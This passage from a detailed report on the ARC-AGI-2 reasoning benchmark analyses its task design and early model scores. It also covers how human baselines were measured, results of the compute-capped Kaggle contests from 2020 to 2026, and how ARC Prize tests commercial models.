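A bigger limitation is that the test checks only whether tasks share a whole solution. Two tasks can both require the solver to find the largest object, as long as the solver then does something different with it in each. This overlap is unavoidable in a benchmark about combining familiar parts, but it lets a model practice the parts, and common ways of joining them, on millions of generated puzzles. The reviewers also could not compare their tasks with synthetic ones that developers had not yet made.

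The makers' other defense was to put more information in each task. A task that contains more is less likely to closely match a stored puzzle, and a rule with more parts takes a longer program to describe. ARC-AGI-2 tasks generally have larger grids, more objects and more concepts. Chollet and colleagues say that, even after compression, each task would contain more bits than one in ARC-AGI-1, but they give no measurement.

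However, bits are a crude measure of difficulty, because a higher count can come from a more complicated picture as well as a more complicated rule. An uncompressed 10-by-10 grid with ten possible colors takes about 332 bits, and a 30-by-30 grid takes about 2,990. A designer could add thousands of bits by scattering random colored cells over the background without making the rule any harder to describe.

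### The first scores

The design seemed to work in early results. Chollet and colleagues published the scores below for the semi-private tasks of both versions, as of May 14, 2025.

| System | Type | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high effort) | OpenAI reasoning model | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| o3 (medium effort) | OpenAI reasoning model | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| ARChitects | 2024 contest winner, test-time training | 56.0% | 2.5% |
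| o4-mini (medium effort) | OpenAI reasoning model | 41.8% | 2.4% |
| Icecuber | 2020 contest winner, program search | 17.0% | 1.6% |
| o1-pro (low effort) | OpenAI reasoning model | 23.3% | 0.9% |
| Claude 3.7 (8K) | Anthropic reasoning model | 21.2% | 0.9% |

The last column shows that systems with very different designs, which scored from 17% to 56% on the first version, all scored close to zero on the second. Their order in that column means almost nothing, because a score of 3.0% is fewer than four tasks out of 120 and the benchmark's makers treat anything below 5% as noise. In the launch table two months earlier, o3-mini at high effort had scored 0.0%.

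The 2020 program's fall to 1.6% is partly a result of how the foundation selected the tasks. It had dropped every task that anyone solved in the 2020 contest, so the program was bound to fail on any private task kept from that contest. The score is informative only about the other tasks, which were not filtered this way and on which the program still did badly. The reasoning models faced a milder version of the same problem, since ARC Prize had written some of the tasks with the models' weaknesses in mind.

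The table also leaves out the most expensive runs. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that both models often timed out or failed to respond at high effort. On ARC-AGI-2, o3 returned answers for only 15 of the 120 tasks and o4-mini for 11, so the foundation excluded these runs. Including them would not have changed the conclusion, because o3 solved about one task and o4-mini about two. The baseline shows that ARC-AGI-2 resisted reasoning models at ordinary budgets. It also resisted pretraining scale, since GPT-4.5, a very large base model, scored 0.0% in the launch table. But the baseline doesn't show what much more test-time compute would have done. At launch, the foundation estimated that the o3 preview might reach 15–20% if it spent thousands of dollars per task.

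The tasks also resisted only briefly. Chollet and colleagues reported that by the end of 2025 the best score was 24% in the contest with capped computing power and 54% for a commercial model with added software for refining its answers.

### Was it the rules or the size of the grids?

Vahdati and colleagues say that the two versions differ systematically only in the number of steps, and they interpret the drop in scores as a failure of composition. But the benchmark's makers also list larger grids and more objects as differences. A language model that reads a grid as rows of digits might fail on a large one even when the rule is simple.

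Results from the first version are good evidence of this problem. Shortly after the o3 preview, the blogger anokas sorted the public tasks by the total number of cells in their examples, in *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*. Earlier models did well on small tasks but badly on those above about 512 cells, and most tasks had around 1,024. People's success didn't depend on size. One reason the models struggled with larger tasks may be that vertically adjacent cells can be 60 tokens apart in the text the model reads.

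Larger tasks might have harder rules, so anokas also changed the size while keeping the rule. anokas took 39 tasks that o1-mini had solved and doubled every row and column, making each grid four times as large. The model solved only eight of the enlarged versions. Chance explains some of the loss, because o1-mini doesn't always repeat a success. When anokas reran 57 tasks that the model had solved in ARC Prize's tests, it solved 39 on the first try, a much smaller drop than the one from 39 to eight.

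Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) make a related argument about vision models in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*. They had a model describe each image separately before it tried to work out the rule, which improved the results substantially. After reading the models' reasoning, they traced about 80% of failures to perception errors. Their puzzles came from three similar datasets, not from ARC-AGI-2, and the models received images, whereas ARC-AGI usually supplies digits. How much of this is perception is also debatable, because deciding that some cells form "an L-shaped object" is already part of solving many of these puzzles.

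Large grids are not an obstacle for every kind of solver. *BDH-CQ* (2026) describes a model that reasons without writing out its steps, and examines how well surface features, such as grid size and the number of colors and objects, predict that model's success on public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Grid size was the best single predictor but still a weak one, with a pseudo-R² of 0.072 (0 means no predictive value). This result is only weak evidence about language models that read digits.

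*Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used small grids, 10 by 10 with one or two objects, to test whether combining rules is hard by itself. In each puzzle, an object's shape triggers one change, its color triggers another, and a neighboring object triggers a third. For example, L-shaped objects might move down, green objects might flip, and objects near a gray diagonal might grow upward. The model has to predict what happens to a green L next to a gray diagonal.

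At low effort, o3-mini got 64% right when given three examples of all three changes together, but 0.5% when given examples of the changes only singly and in pairs. Grid size was the same in both tests, so it can't explain the difference. The second test is harder than ARC-AGI-2 in one respect, because the examples in an ARC-AGI-2 task show the complete rule. The first test is therefore the closer match, and o3-mini scored far higher on it than the 3.0% it got on ARC-AGI-2 at high effort.

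Training also helped a great deal with the harder test. A network with only 5.7 million parameters, trained on other combinations of the same kinds of change, got 78% right on combinations it had never seen. The language model from the ARChitects' winning 2024 entry also reached 78% after training on the examples in each puzzle, up from 0.7% without that step. Yet the ARChitects' system scored 2.5% on ARC-AGI-2. Since it could combine three familiar changes on a small grid, its failure on the benchmark must have had other causes as well, such as larger grids, unfamiliar operations or longer chains of steps.

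Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation either. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that people took an average of about 30 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 5 minutes to solve an ARC-AGI-2 task, while the earlier technical report puts the ARC-AGI-2 average at 2.7 minutes. Larger grids take longer to fill in, but if anokas is right that size hardly affects whether people succeed, much of the extra time probably went into working out the rules.

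## Human testing: who solved the tasks and what the human baseline means

ARC Prize's guideline for its tasks is "easy for humans, hard for AI", and checking the first half requires testing people. These tests show that almost every task can be solved by at least some ordinary people, but a typical person fails about a third of them. The "100%" that ARC Prize gives for humans on ARC-AGI-2 is therefore easy to mistake for a typical person's score.

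### ARC-AGI-1: two testers and 1,729 crowd workers

For years, the only official evidence that people could solve the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks came from two testers. They scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved all 100 tasks. Chollet and colleagues don't describe the pair, though they attribute scores above 97% to people "at the higher end of the intelligence distribution". They also list the lack of a proper human baseline as one of the first version's faults.

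In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test on the 800 public tasks. They recruited 1,729 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Most participants received five random tasks, so 10 to 12 people attempted each one. Participants earned $10, with a possible $1 bonus, and had no time limit on any task. They had three attempts at each task and learned after each attempt whether it was right.

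| Attempts allowed | Average, 400 training tasks | Average, 400 evaluation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One | 59.9% | 47.8% |
| Two | 72.6% | 60.2% |
| Three | 76.2% | 64.2% |

For 790 of the 800 tasks, at least one person found the solution within three attempts. The other ten may also be solvable, since only about ten people tried each one.

Later sources often mix these averages up. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2, it gave 64.2% as the human average on the first version and said all scores in the table allowed two attempts. But 64.2% is the average for three attempts, and the average for two is 60.2%. The foundation's leaderboard has also listed the average Mechanical Turk worker at 77%, which is close to the result on the easier training tasks. None of these averages comes from the private tasks. Chollet and colleagues say the public evaluation tasks have generally proved easier than the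 private ones, so an average person might score below 60% on the private set.

The averages are also uncertain because 242 of the 946 participants on the evaluation tasks left before finishing. The three-attempt average would fall to 55.9% if they had failed every task they skipped, and rise to 68.9% if they had solved them all. LeGris and colleagues consider both extremes unrealistic.

Effort probably varied too. A third of the participants solved every evaluation task they tried, while 17% solved none. About 9% of the wrong answers were copies of a grid already on the screen, which suggests that some people had given up or misunderstood the instructions. LeGris and colleagues therefore separate performance (what people score under particular conditions) from competence (what they are able to do). Their averages measure how paid internet workers performed at that rate of pay. *Distinguishing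 Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) applies the same distinction to people and models on ConceptARC, a related set of puzzles.

The study also supports anokas's observation that larger grids don't make the puzzles much harder for people. The correlation between output grid size and people's success was only −0.16 on the training tasks and effectively zero (−0.02) on the evaluation tasks.

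### The ARC-AGI-2 study

For the second version, the foundation ran its own tests with 407 people in 515 sessions between November 2024 and May 2025. Chollet and colleagues describe the participants as members of the general public in San Diego. After a short survey and a tutorial, they worked alone at computers in a conference room, with up to 34 people at a time. Participants received $115–150 for each 90-minute session, plus $5 for every task solved.

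The foundation tested 1,417 candidate tasks, which contained 1,848 test pairs (a test input and its correct output). About a third of the tasks had more than one test pair. Participants made 13,405 attempts at test pairs, of which 8,277 (62%) succeeded. The median attempt took 2.3 minutes.

An "attempt" here means looking at a task for more than five seconds, so someone who looked at a puzzle for ten seconds and moved on counts as having failed it. Successful attempts took a median of 2.2 minutes and earned up to $5 each, so a participant who was stuck could usually earn more by trying another puzzle. The 62% probably understates what the same people could have done with a fixed set of tasks and plenty of time.

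A candidate task passed if at least two people solved "one or more sub-pairs" within two attempts. On a task with two test inputs, each person might have solved only one. A model that did the same would get no credit for the task, or half credit if the scoring counted each input separately. Chollet and colleagues add that two outside testers "completed" every task in the three evaluation sets. If that means they got every test pair right, then people fully solved every task in those sets, but the report doesn't say so explicitly.

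### What "humans 100%" means

Suppose four people attempt the same six candidate tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Solved | Failed | Failed | Solved | Solved | Failed |
| Ben | Solved | Solved | Failed | Failed | Failed | Solved |
| Carla | Failed | Solved | Solved | Failed | Solved | Failed |
| Dev | Failed | Failed | Solved | Solved | Failed | Failed |
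| Number who solved it | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Only Ben solved task 6, so the organizers dropped it. At least two people solved each of the remaining five tasks, so humans scored 100% under the foundation's rule. But on average, each person solved only half of those five, and the best solved three. Dropping every task that didn't meet the rule guaranteed the 100%. Dropping task 6 also raised the average from 46% to 50%.

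The average participant in the study attempted about 33 of the 1,848 test pairs, so nobody came close to taking the full evaluation set. The study therefore can't show whether any one person could solve all 120 semi-private tasks.

Critics of the leaderboard have objected that its human line encourages a false comparison. In the launch table, the row labeled "Human panel (at least 2 humans)" gives 98% for ARC-AGI-1 and 100% for ARC-AGI-2. The 98% matches the score of one person who attempted all 100 private tasks, while the 100% combines the successes of hundreds of people. A reader could easily conclude that ARC-AGI-2 is slightly easier for people, and the launch announcement encouraged this reading by saying that ARC-AGI-2 kept "the same relative ease for humans". The technical report describes ARC-AGI-2 as harder, since people could solve many ARC-AGI-1 tasks almost instantly and all the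 new ones require deliberate thought.

The critics are right that the human 100% can't be compared directly with a model's score, which comes from a single system that has to attempt every task. A fair comparison would pool the answers of many models and count a task as solved if at least two got it right. In the 2020 competition, the pooled entries scored more than twice as high as the winner.

The foundation's closest thing to a reply came before this criticism. Its president, Greg Kamradt, told Scientific American, in *AI's Achilles Heel*, that the average person scored 66% on ARC-AGI-2, while the combined answers of five to ten people would include a correct answer to every question. Kamradt thereby conceded the main point, although he also said in the interview that "the average human can do these tasks".

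### Where 53%, 60%, 66% and 75% come from

At least five different averages describe the same study:

| Figure | How it is calculated | Tasks it covers |
|---|---|---|
| About 53% | People who solved a task (about 4.8 on average), divided by an assumed 9 who tried it | Semi-private evaluation tasks |
| 60% | Not stated | Semi-private evaluation tasks, according to a note under the launch table |
| 62% | Successful attempts at test pairs, divided by all attempts | All candidates, including rejected ones |
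| 66% | Successful attempts at test pairs, divided by all attempts | Tasks that passed selection |
| 75% | Success rate on each task, averaged over the tasks | Tasks that passed selection |

The critics calculated the 53% themselves. They read the average number of solvers from a chart in the technical report and took the number of testers from a summary in which Chollet and colleagues say about 9 or 10 people attempted each task. With 10 testers, the result would be 48%.

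But Kamradt gave a different number in *Arc-AGI-2 and ARC Prize 2025*, a Hacker News discussion on launch day. He said the average was seven testers per task, which would make the result 69%. The study's totals fit his number better, since 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test pairs is 7.3 per pair. However, that average covers all the candidate tasks, and the evaluation tasks may have had more testers than the rest. Eight testers per task would give exactly 60%, the figure in the launch table. That may be a coincidence, especially since testing continued for up to two months after the launch.

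The 66% and 75% differ because the number of testers per task ranged from two to ten, and averaging by task gives a small group as much weight as a large one. Suppose two people try an easy task and both solve it, while ten people try a hard one and five solve it. The success rates are 100% and 50%, which average to 75%, but only seven of the twelve attempts succeeded, or 58%.

Chollet and colleagues have also changed how they describe the 66%. It was the share of tasks that the average test-taker solved in the May 2025 version of their report, but became the share of all attempted test pairs that people solved in the January 2026 version. The two measures can differ if some people attempted many more puzzles than others. Neither version limits the 66% or the 75% to the evaluation sets, so both figures may include public training tasks, where the foundation put the puzzles most people found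 easy.

Of these figures, 60% is therefore the best to compare with a model's score on the semi-private tasks, with a plausible range of about 50% to 70%. At the launch, the foundation promised to publish the results for the public tasks, and it has since released data from the study, so others can calculate a firmer average for those tasks. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* goes further by listing how many people attempted and solved each public game.

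The choice of baseline affects when machines can be said to have overtaken people. In December 2025, The Decoder (2025) reported that a system built by the startup Poetiq on GPT-5.2 had scored 75% on the public tasks, and described this as the first time a system had passed the average human score of 60%. That score equals the 75% average and is far below the 100% line. GPT-6.2's 95.8% in November 2026 is above every estimate of the average person's score, but still below 100%, which no individual is known to have reached.

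### What selecting tasks by human success can show

Passing the two-person rule is good evidence that a task makes sense. If two people independently produce the same grid from the same examples, the examples probably contain enough information to solve the task, and the solution can't depend on something only the task's author knew. A model's failure on such a task is more informative because the puzzle can't have been impossible.

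A task can pass this rule and still be hard for most people. If only one person in nine can solve a task and nine random people try it, there is about a 26% chance that at least two will succeed, which is enough for it to pass. The technical report's chart shows more than 300 candidate tasks that fewer than two people solved. Since so many candidates were too hard, some similar ones probably passed by luck.

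Low success rates could also mean that a puzzle has several reasonable answers. ARC Prize acknowledges that some tasks are deliberately ambiguous and gives this as one reason for allowing two attempts. If a task had three equally good answers, even a perfect solver with two guesses would fail a third of the time. The latest model scores suggest that such tasks are rare, because a model could hardly reach 95.8% if many of them required luck. Models may have learned which answers the puzzle makers tend to prefer, but difficulty is a simpler explanation for most human failures.

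The gap between people and models also depends on how the tasks were selected. The foundation kept tasks that people had solved and wrote some of them around the known weaknesses of reasoning models. Even if people and models were equally good across all possible puzzles, people would do better on a set chosen this way. The gap in early 2025 was evidence that people could solve some simple-looking puzzles that models couldn't, but its size is a poor measure of how much better people were at reasoning in general.

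Human success also doesn't show that people and models start with the same relevant knowledge. The two-person rule can't measure how much people benefit from a lifetime of looking at objects, or models from practice on similar puzzles.

The survey offers some evidence that the tasks don't require specialist training. Chollet and colleagues found no clear, statistically significant relationship between performance and occupation, programming skill, mathematical background or self-reported aptitude for puzzles. They conclude that the tasks test general problem-solving.

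The result fits that conclusion but supports it only weakly. Each person attempted only about 33 test pairs, so chance alone could easily move a score by eight points in either direction, and getting harder or easier tasks could move it further. This noise would make a modest advantage for programmers or mathematicians hard to detect. Chollet and colleagues don't report how large any of the differences were.

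The lack of a link between scores and education or mathematical ability also slightly weakens the claim that the benchmark measures fluid intelligence, because scores on other reasoning tests usually rise with both. Participants' performance varied considerably, and the faster ones tended to be more accurate, so some people do seem to be better at these puzzles, but the survey didn't identify what they had in common.

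## Competitions with capped computing power, 2020 to 2026

Most ARC-AGI contests limit the computing power that entrants can use. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, runs each entrant's program on a fixed computer, with hidden tasks, a time limit and no internet connection, so entrants can't rent extra processors for the test or send the puzzles to a large commercial model. For comparison, a person usually solves an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle in two or three minutes with no equipment beyond a screen.

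The contests are a kind of natural experiment, because if scores rise while the hardware stays the same, the cause must be better software or something the entrants did beforehand. The organizers changed both the hardware and the benchmark between 2024 and 2025, so scores from those two years aren't comparable. Scores from 2025 and 2026 are easier to compare because neither changed.

| Contest | Benchmark | Team | Main method | Score on private tasks |
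|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | Icecuber | Search over hand-written operations | 20% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | MindsAI (code not published) | Test-time training | 55.5% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | the ARChitects (official winner) | Test-time training | 53.5% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | NVARC | Synthetic tasks and test-time training | 24.03% |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Fields Model | Not described in press reports | 91.25% |

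### The limits

In 2024, entrants had one P100 GPU (a processor that does many calculations at once) and 12 hours for 100 private tasks, or about seven minutes per task. Chollet and colleagues valued the computing at about $10 per entry.

Since 2025, entrants have had four L4 GPUs, with 24 gigabytes of memory each, and 12 hours for 240 tasks, which works out to three minutes and about $0.20 per task. The o3 preview's cheaper run on ARC-AGI-1, at an estimated $200 per task, cost a thousand times as much. Each contest run covers both the semi-private tasks, whose score appears in the public standings, and the private tasks, whose score determines the final ranking. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the rules for 2026, requires prizewinners to publish their code.

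Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, calculated what these limits allow a reasoning model to do. The 27-billion-parameter model in one of their contest entries wrote about 490 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, or 21 million in 12 hours. They estimated that the 240 tasks contain about 340 test inputs. This leaves 62,000 tokens for each input, enough for one long attempt but not two.

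### 2020: searching through hand-written operations

Icecuber won the 2020 contest using only program search. Suppose the rule of a hidden task is to cut out the smallest object and mirror it. The program first tries each operation in its library alone, but none reproduces the example outputs. "Cut out the smallest object" leaves the object facing the wrong way, and "mirror the grid" doesn't remove the other objects. The program then applies every operation to each of these results and finds that "cut out the smallest object, then mirror it" matches all the example outputs.

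The programmer wrote both operations before the contest, so the computer discovered only how to combine them. Search worked much better than deep learning at the time. No neural network scored above 1% in that contest, and GPT-3 got 0% on the public evaluation tasks.

Progress over the next few years was slow. Programmers improved their libraries, including one by Michael Hodel that Chollet and colleagues single out, but the best private score was still only 33% at the end of 2023. Search remained competitive in 2024, when Agnis Liukis's exhaustive search program scored 40% and took third place, level with the second-placed entry. A cap on computing power therefore doesn't rule out brute force in the sense of blind program search, because 12 hours on one machine is enough if the solutions are short enough.

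### 2024: training the model again on every task

MindsAI, a team that included Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman, began using test-time training in 2023. The team first trains a language model on many ARC-like puzzles. Then, for each hidden task, the program makes practice puzzles from that task's own examples. If there are three example pairs, it hides each output in turn and trains the model to predict it from the other two pairs. Rotating and mirroring the grids gives eight versions of each practice puzzle, so three become 24, and swapping colors produces many more.

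Training on these puzzles adjusts the model's weights toward the rule the puzzles share. Many teams save time with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. The adjusted model then predicts the output for the real test input. The program starts again from the original model for the next task.

The ARChitects added a method for choosing an answer. According to Nguyen and Trinh, the program searches through possible output grids and abandons any whose probability falls below a cutoff. It then presents the puzzle in several rotated and mirrored forms and measures the probability the model assigns to each remaining candidate in each form. This can expose a mistake that is probable in only one form, since a correct answer should be probable in all of them.

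The ARChitects scored 53.5% with an eight-billion-parameter model. MindsAI scored 55.5%, up from 33% a year earlier, but chose not to publish its code and so couldn't win a prize. Chollet and colleagues reported that no model that predicts output grids directly had scored above 11% without test-time training. They took this as evidence that a model with fixed weights can't adapt to a new task.

The entries on either side of that gap differed in other ways. Mondorf and colleagues' experiment is better evidence because the same model went from 0.7% to 78% on their puzzles once it could train on the examples in each one. But the general claim about fixed weights soon proved wrong. In December 2024, the o3 preview scored 76% on the semi-private tasks with long reasoning and no change to its weights.

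ARC Prize also ran a second leaderboard in 2024, on which entrants could use the internet and spend up to $10,000, about 1,000 times the Kaggle budget. Jeremy Berman came first with 53.6% on the semi-private tasks, almost exactly the ARChitects' score on the private ones. Chollet and colleagues concluded that massive computation might not be necessary to beat the benchmark. The near tie shows that a good method could make up for a far smaller budget. It doesn't prove that the extra computation was useless, because the two entries used different methods on different tasks.

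### 2025: millions of practice puzzles

The 2025 contest switched to ARC-AGI-2, on which the ARChitects' winning system from 2024 had scored 2.5%. The ARChitects reworked it and made the scoring step 5.8 times as fast, which let them compare candidates in 32 versions of the puzzle instead of eight. By August 2025 the reworked system had reached 16.94% in the public standings. The ARChitects had therefore reversed some of the drop in score on ARC-AGI-2 without a new kind of model.

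They still thought the approach would not be enough and switched to a masked diffusion model. Such a model starts with a blank output grid and fills it in over several rounds, instead of writing it out in order from the top left. They finished second, scoring 16.53% on the private tasks.

NVIDIA researchers Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget won with 24.03%, under the team name NVARC. Most of their work took place before the contest run:

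1. They generated a large set of synthetic tasks and added existing collections of ARC-like puzzles, including Re-ARC.
2. They multiplied these into 3.26 million training samples through changes such as rotation and recoloring.
3. They trained a model with at most four billion parameters to read a puzzle and write out the answer grid.
4. During the run, the program trained the model again on each hidden task's examples and chose answers in much the same way as the ARChitects had in 2024.

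The final entry also included parts based on the Tiny Recursive Model, which is discussed below.

Writing programs worked much less well. Trelis's *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* describes about three months of work on systems that wrote a Python program for each puzzle. The result was a score of 1.67% on the semi-private tasks, or two out of 120.

Scores in the public standings tended to be higher than the final ones. In one version of the standings reported by Chollet and colleagues, Guillermo Barbadillo had 11.94% and MindsAI had 15.42%, but their private scores were 6.53% and 12.64%. Entrants can submit many times and keep whichever program does best, which favors programs that happen to suit the semi-private tasks. Scores also vary by chance. When Nguyen and Trinh repeatedly ran identical versions of NVARC's model on the same tasks, the scores had a standard deviation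 of 1.94 points, so a lead of two or three points in a single run is weak evidence that one program is better than another.

### 2026: four teams pass 85%

ARC Prize released the results of the 2026 contest on December 4. Faisal reported that four teams scored above 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, and the research company Tufa Labs came second. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same score. The score equals 109.5 of the 120 tasks, because a solver gets half credit for solving one of a task's two test inputs.

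The private score nearly quadrupled in a year with the same GPUs and time limit. More hardware during the test can't explain that, so the improvement must have come from the models, the software around them, or preparation. Contest systems running on small offline computers also almost caught up with commercial ones. At the end of 2025, the best contest score was 24%, compared with 54% for a commercial model with added software. A year later the scores were 91.25% and 95.8%. The comparison is inexact because the commercial scores are for semi-private tasks, and scores near 100% leave less room for a gap.

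Neither news report explains how Chen's system works or what data it trained on. Faisal attributes the year's overall progress to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation", which could describe many of the entries since 2023. The hardware sets a rough limit on the model's size. Four L4 GPUs have 96 gigabytes of memory in total, and a model stored at four bits per parameter needs half a gigabyte per billion parameters. The largest model that could fit would have about 190 billion parameters, with no memory left for working through a puzzle. Heavier compression or swapping parts of the model in from slower memory could raise that limit.

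Nguyen and Trinh describe in detail what was possible under the cap in 2026, although their best entry scored only 56.67% on the semi-private tasks. They built systems around three models that anyone can download.

The smallest was NVARC's four-billion-parameter model, which averaged 28.96% as released. Further training on 1,920 real ARC tasks raised the average to 31.72%, and better use of the four GPUs raised it to 33.06%.

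The second was Qwen3.8-27B, a reasoning model. Its score rose from 26.81% to 44.03%, mostly through better time management. The software stopped each chain of reasoning at a set length, since a long one could use up time meant for other puzzles. It also started a first attempt at every puzzle before giving any puzzle a second. After each answer, the model wrote a Python program for the puzzle's rule, and the software checked it against the examples. A program that reproduced all of them usually gave a correct second answer. ARC Prize had measured 42.36% for the original model with no time limit, so the limit did little to lower this system's score once the scheduling was good.

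The third model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, has 125 billion parameters but uses only six billion for each token. It divides much of its network into "experts" and sends each token to a few of them. All the experts still have to fit in memory, so Nguyen and Trinh removed the less useful ones, cutting the number per layer from 512 to 296. Together with other savings, this made room for 3.6 times as much working text and let the model work on more puzzles at once. With a tool for checking its programs, the model scored 56.67%.

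The cap leaves room for more than tiny models, but entrants must economize on memory and time. Much of the progress that Nguyen and Trinh document is engineering to reduce the use of both.

A separate Kaggle contest in 2026 used ARC-AGI-3. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) gives the contest's limits as one GPU and nine hours for all the hidden games, again with no network access. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, according to Faisal. This score measures how efficiently an entry uses actions, so it isn't comparable with the ARC-AGI-2 results.

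### How small can a solver be?

Some researchers have used much smaller systems that don't start from a language model. Most of their scores are on the public evaluation tasks, which anyone can study and which have generally been easier than the private ones. In 2024, for example, Akyürek and colleagues' test-time training system scored 62.8% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1 but 47.5% on the semi-private ones. The scores below are therefore weaker evidence than the contest results.

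| System | Parameters in the main network | Parameters in total | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | No neural network | None | Not given | 13.33% |
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 76,000 | 20% | 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 455 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 475 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| CHARM | 14 million | 44 million | 84.0% | 46.7% |

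The figures for the last three come from *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (2026), which introduces CHARM. The totals are for the versions used on ARC-AGI-1.

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has the least prior training of the neural networks. It starts with random weights and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It is trained to find the shortest description of that puzzle. If every output is the input turned upside down, a description that includes the rule "turn it upside down" is shorter than one that lists each output cell by cell. A network that finds a short description has often found the rule and can then fill in the missing output.

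That 20% on the public tasks is impressive for a network about 50,000 times smaller than NVARC's. But CompressARC is slow, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on an ordinary graphics card, according to Chollet and colleagues. At that speed, 240 puzzles would take 80 hours on one card or 20 hours on four, well over the contest limit. It also contains some prior knowledge, because its designers built symmetries into the network.

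The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau solves a puzzle by repeatedly revising a draft answer. It also keeps a set of internal values that work like scratch notes. The network updates the notes several times based on the puzzle and the draft, then uses them to improve the draft. It repeats this cycle up to 16 times, so a small network can perform many steps of computation.

TRM grew out of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which pairs a slower network for planning with a faster one for detail. TRM uses one smaller network and scores slightly higher. The hierarchy was therefore probably not why the earlier model worked, though the two systems also differ in other ways.

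The often-quoted figure of seven million parameters is also misleading, because it counts only the network that does the revising. TRM also stores a table with a separate set of learned values for each task, which brings its total on ARC-AGI-1 to 455 million. CHARM replaces the table with a compact memory, so its total is much lower even though its network is larger.

Small networks can also be cheap to train. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer (the type of network used in language models) from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The network was trained on the training and evaluation puzzles together, with the test answers hidden. It matched TRM on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks and scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

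AlexNot, the search program by Case and Danger, costs even less, at about $0.000035 per task. Its 13.33% is a public score, though they compare it with the top three private scores of 2025. They also combined AlexNot with NVARC's system, and the combination scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. Their conclusion that neural and symbolic methods work better together is plausible, but Nguyen and Trinh's average for the released NVARC model was 2.6 points lower, which isn't much more than the usual variation between runs.

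The best evidence that small models can solve hidden tasks comes from the 2026 contest. According to Faisal, a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% in the public standings, which ARC Prize based on the semi-private tasks. It scored higher than NVARC did in the same kind of standings, though it was about a fiftieth of the size of NVARC's model and had no general training on text. This suggests that solving a third of ARC-AGI-2 requires neither a large model nor broad knowledge of the world.

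### The cost of preparation

The contest rules limit the computing power a program can use during the run, but not what its makers can spend beforehand. A full run in 2025 cost about $48. A team could spend a year and millions of dollars generating puzzles and training a model on them, and the official cost would still be about $48.

Even small models can be trained extensively, as NVARC's was on 3.26 million samples. Nguyen and Trinh downloaded two reasoning models that had already been through expensive general training. If a contest score rises because the available open models have improved, part of the gain comes from pretraining that someone else paid for.

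More training data doesn't always help. Nguyen and Trinh generated 95,993 tasks from 12,000 different rules and checked that simple shortcuts could not solve them. NVARC's model scored 28.61% after training on these and the 1,920 real tasks, but averaged 31.72% after training on the real tasks alone. The synthetic tasks were not much like the real ones. Only 10% of their grid pairs had an output the same shape as the input, compared with 70% in the public evaluation set, and their input grids were typically twice as large.

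CHARM's results show the opposite effect with data closer to the benchmark. *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* compares versions of the system with the same main network and training schedule. Adding new examples of the public training tasks, taken from Re-ARC, raised the score on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks from about 60% to 72.5% without enlarging the network. With more of this data and the compact memory, the score reached about 81%.

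A hardware cap limits computation, which Chollet's formula ignores, but does not limit the practice and prior knowledge that the formula counts. Chen's system scored 91.25%, so a modest computer can solve nearly all of these puzzles, but the score doesn't measure how much practice the system needed first. Because the winners had to publish their code, other researchers can try to find out by training the same systems on less data.

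## How the official leaderboard tests models and reports their scores

Companies such as OpenAI and Google offer their largest commercial models only over the internet, so the offline contest machines can't run them. ARC Prize tests these models itself and publishes the results on its Verified Leaderboard, which grew out of the second leaderboard it opened in 2024.

### One run, from settings to score

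To test a new reasoning model on ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize first writes a configuration file with the model's name, reasoning level and token limits, according to its *Official Testing Policy*. The file also contains the model's list prices. In an example from *Testing systems with ARC-AGI* (2024), ARC Prize's guide to its testing software, GPT-4o costs $5 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

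The software then sends the 120 semi-private tasks to the model through the company's API, which lets outside programs use the model. Each message presents the example pairs and test input as text, with the colors as digits. The model replies with an output grid and gets two attempts at each test input. If the connection fails, the software resends the request without counting it as an attempt.

The model can't run code or search the web. ARC Prize is particularly strict about web search because a search query could leak a hidden task. The model has to reach the answer through its own reasoning, which a company can make as long as its token limits allow. A separate program compares the answers with the solutions, which stay with ARC Prize.

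ARC Prize marks unfinished tasks as wrong. If repeated timeouts prevent a model from finishing the test at a given reasoning level, ARC Prize may leave that level out and explain why, as it did with the high-effort runs of o3 and o4-mini in 2025.

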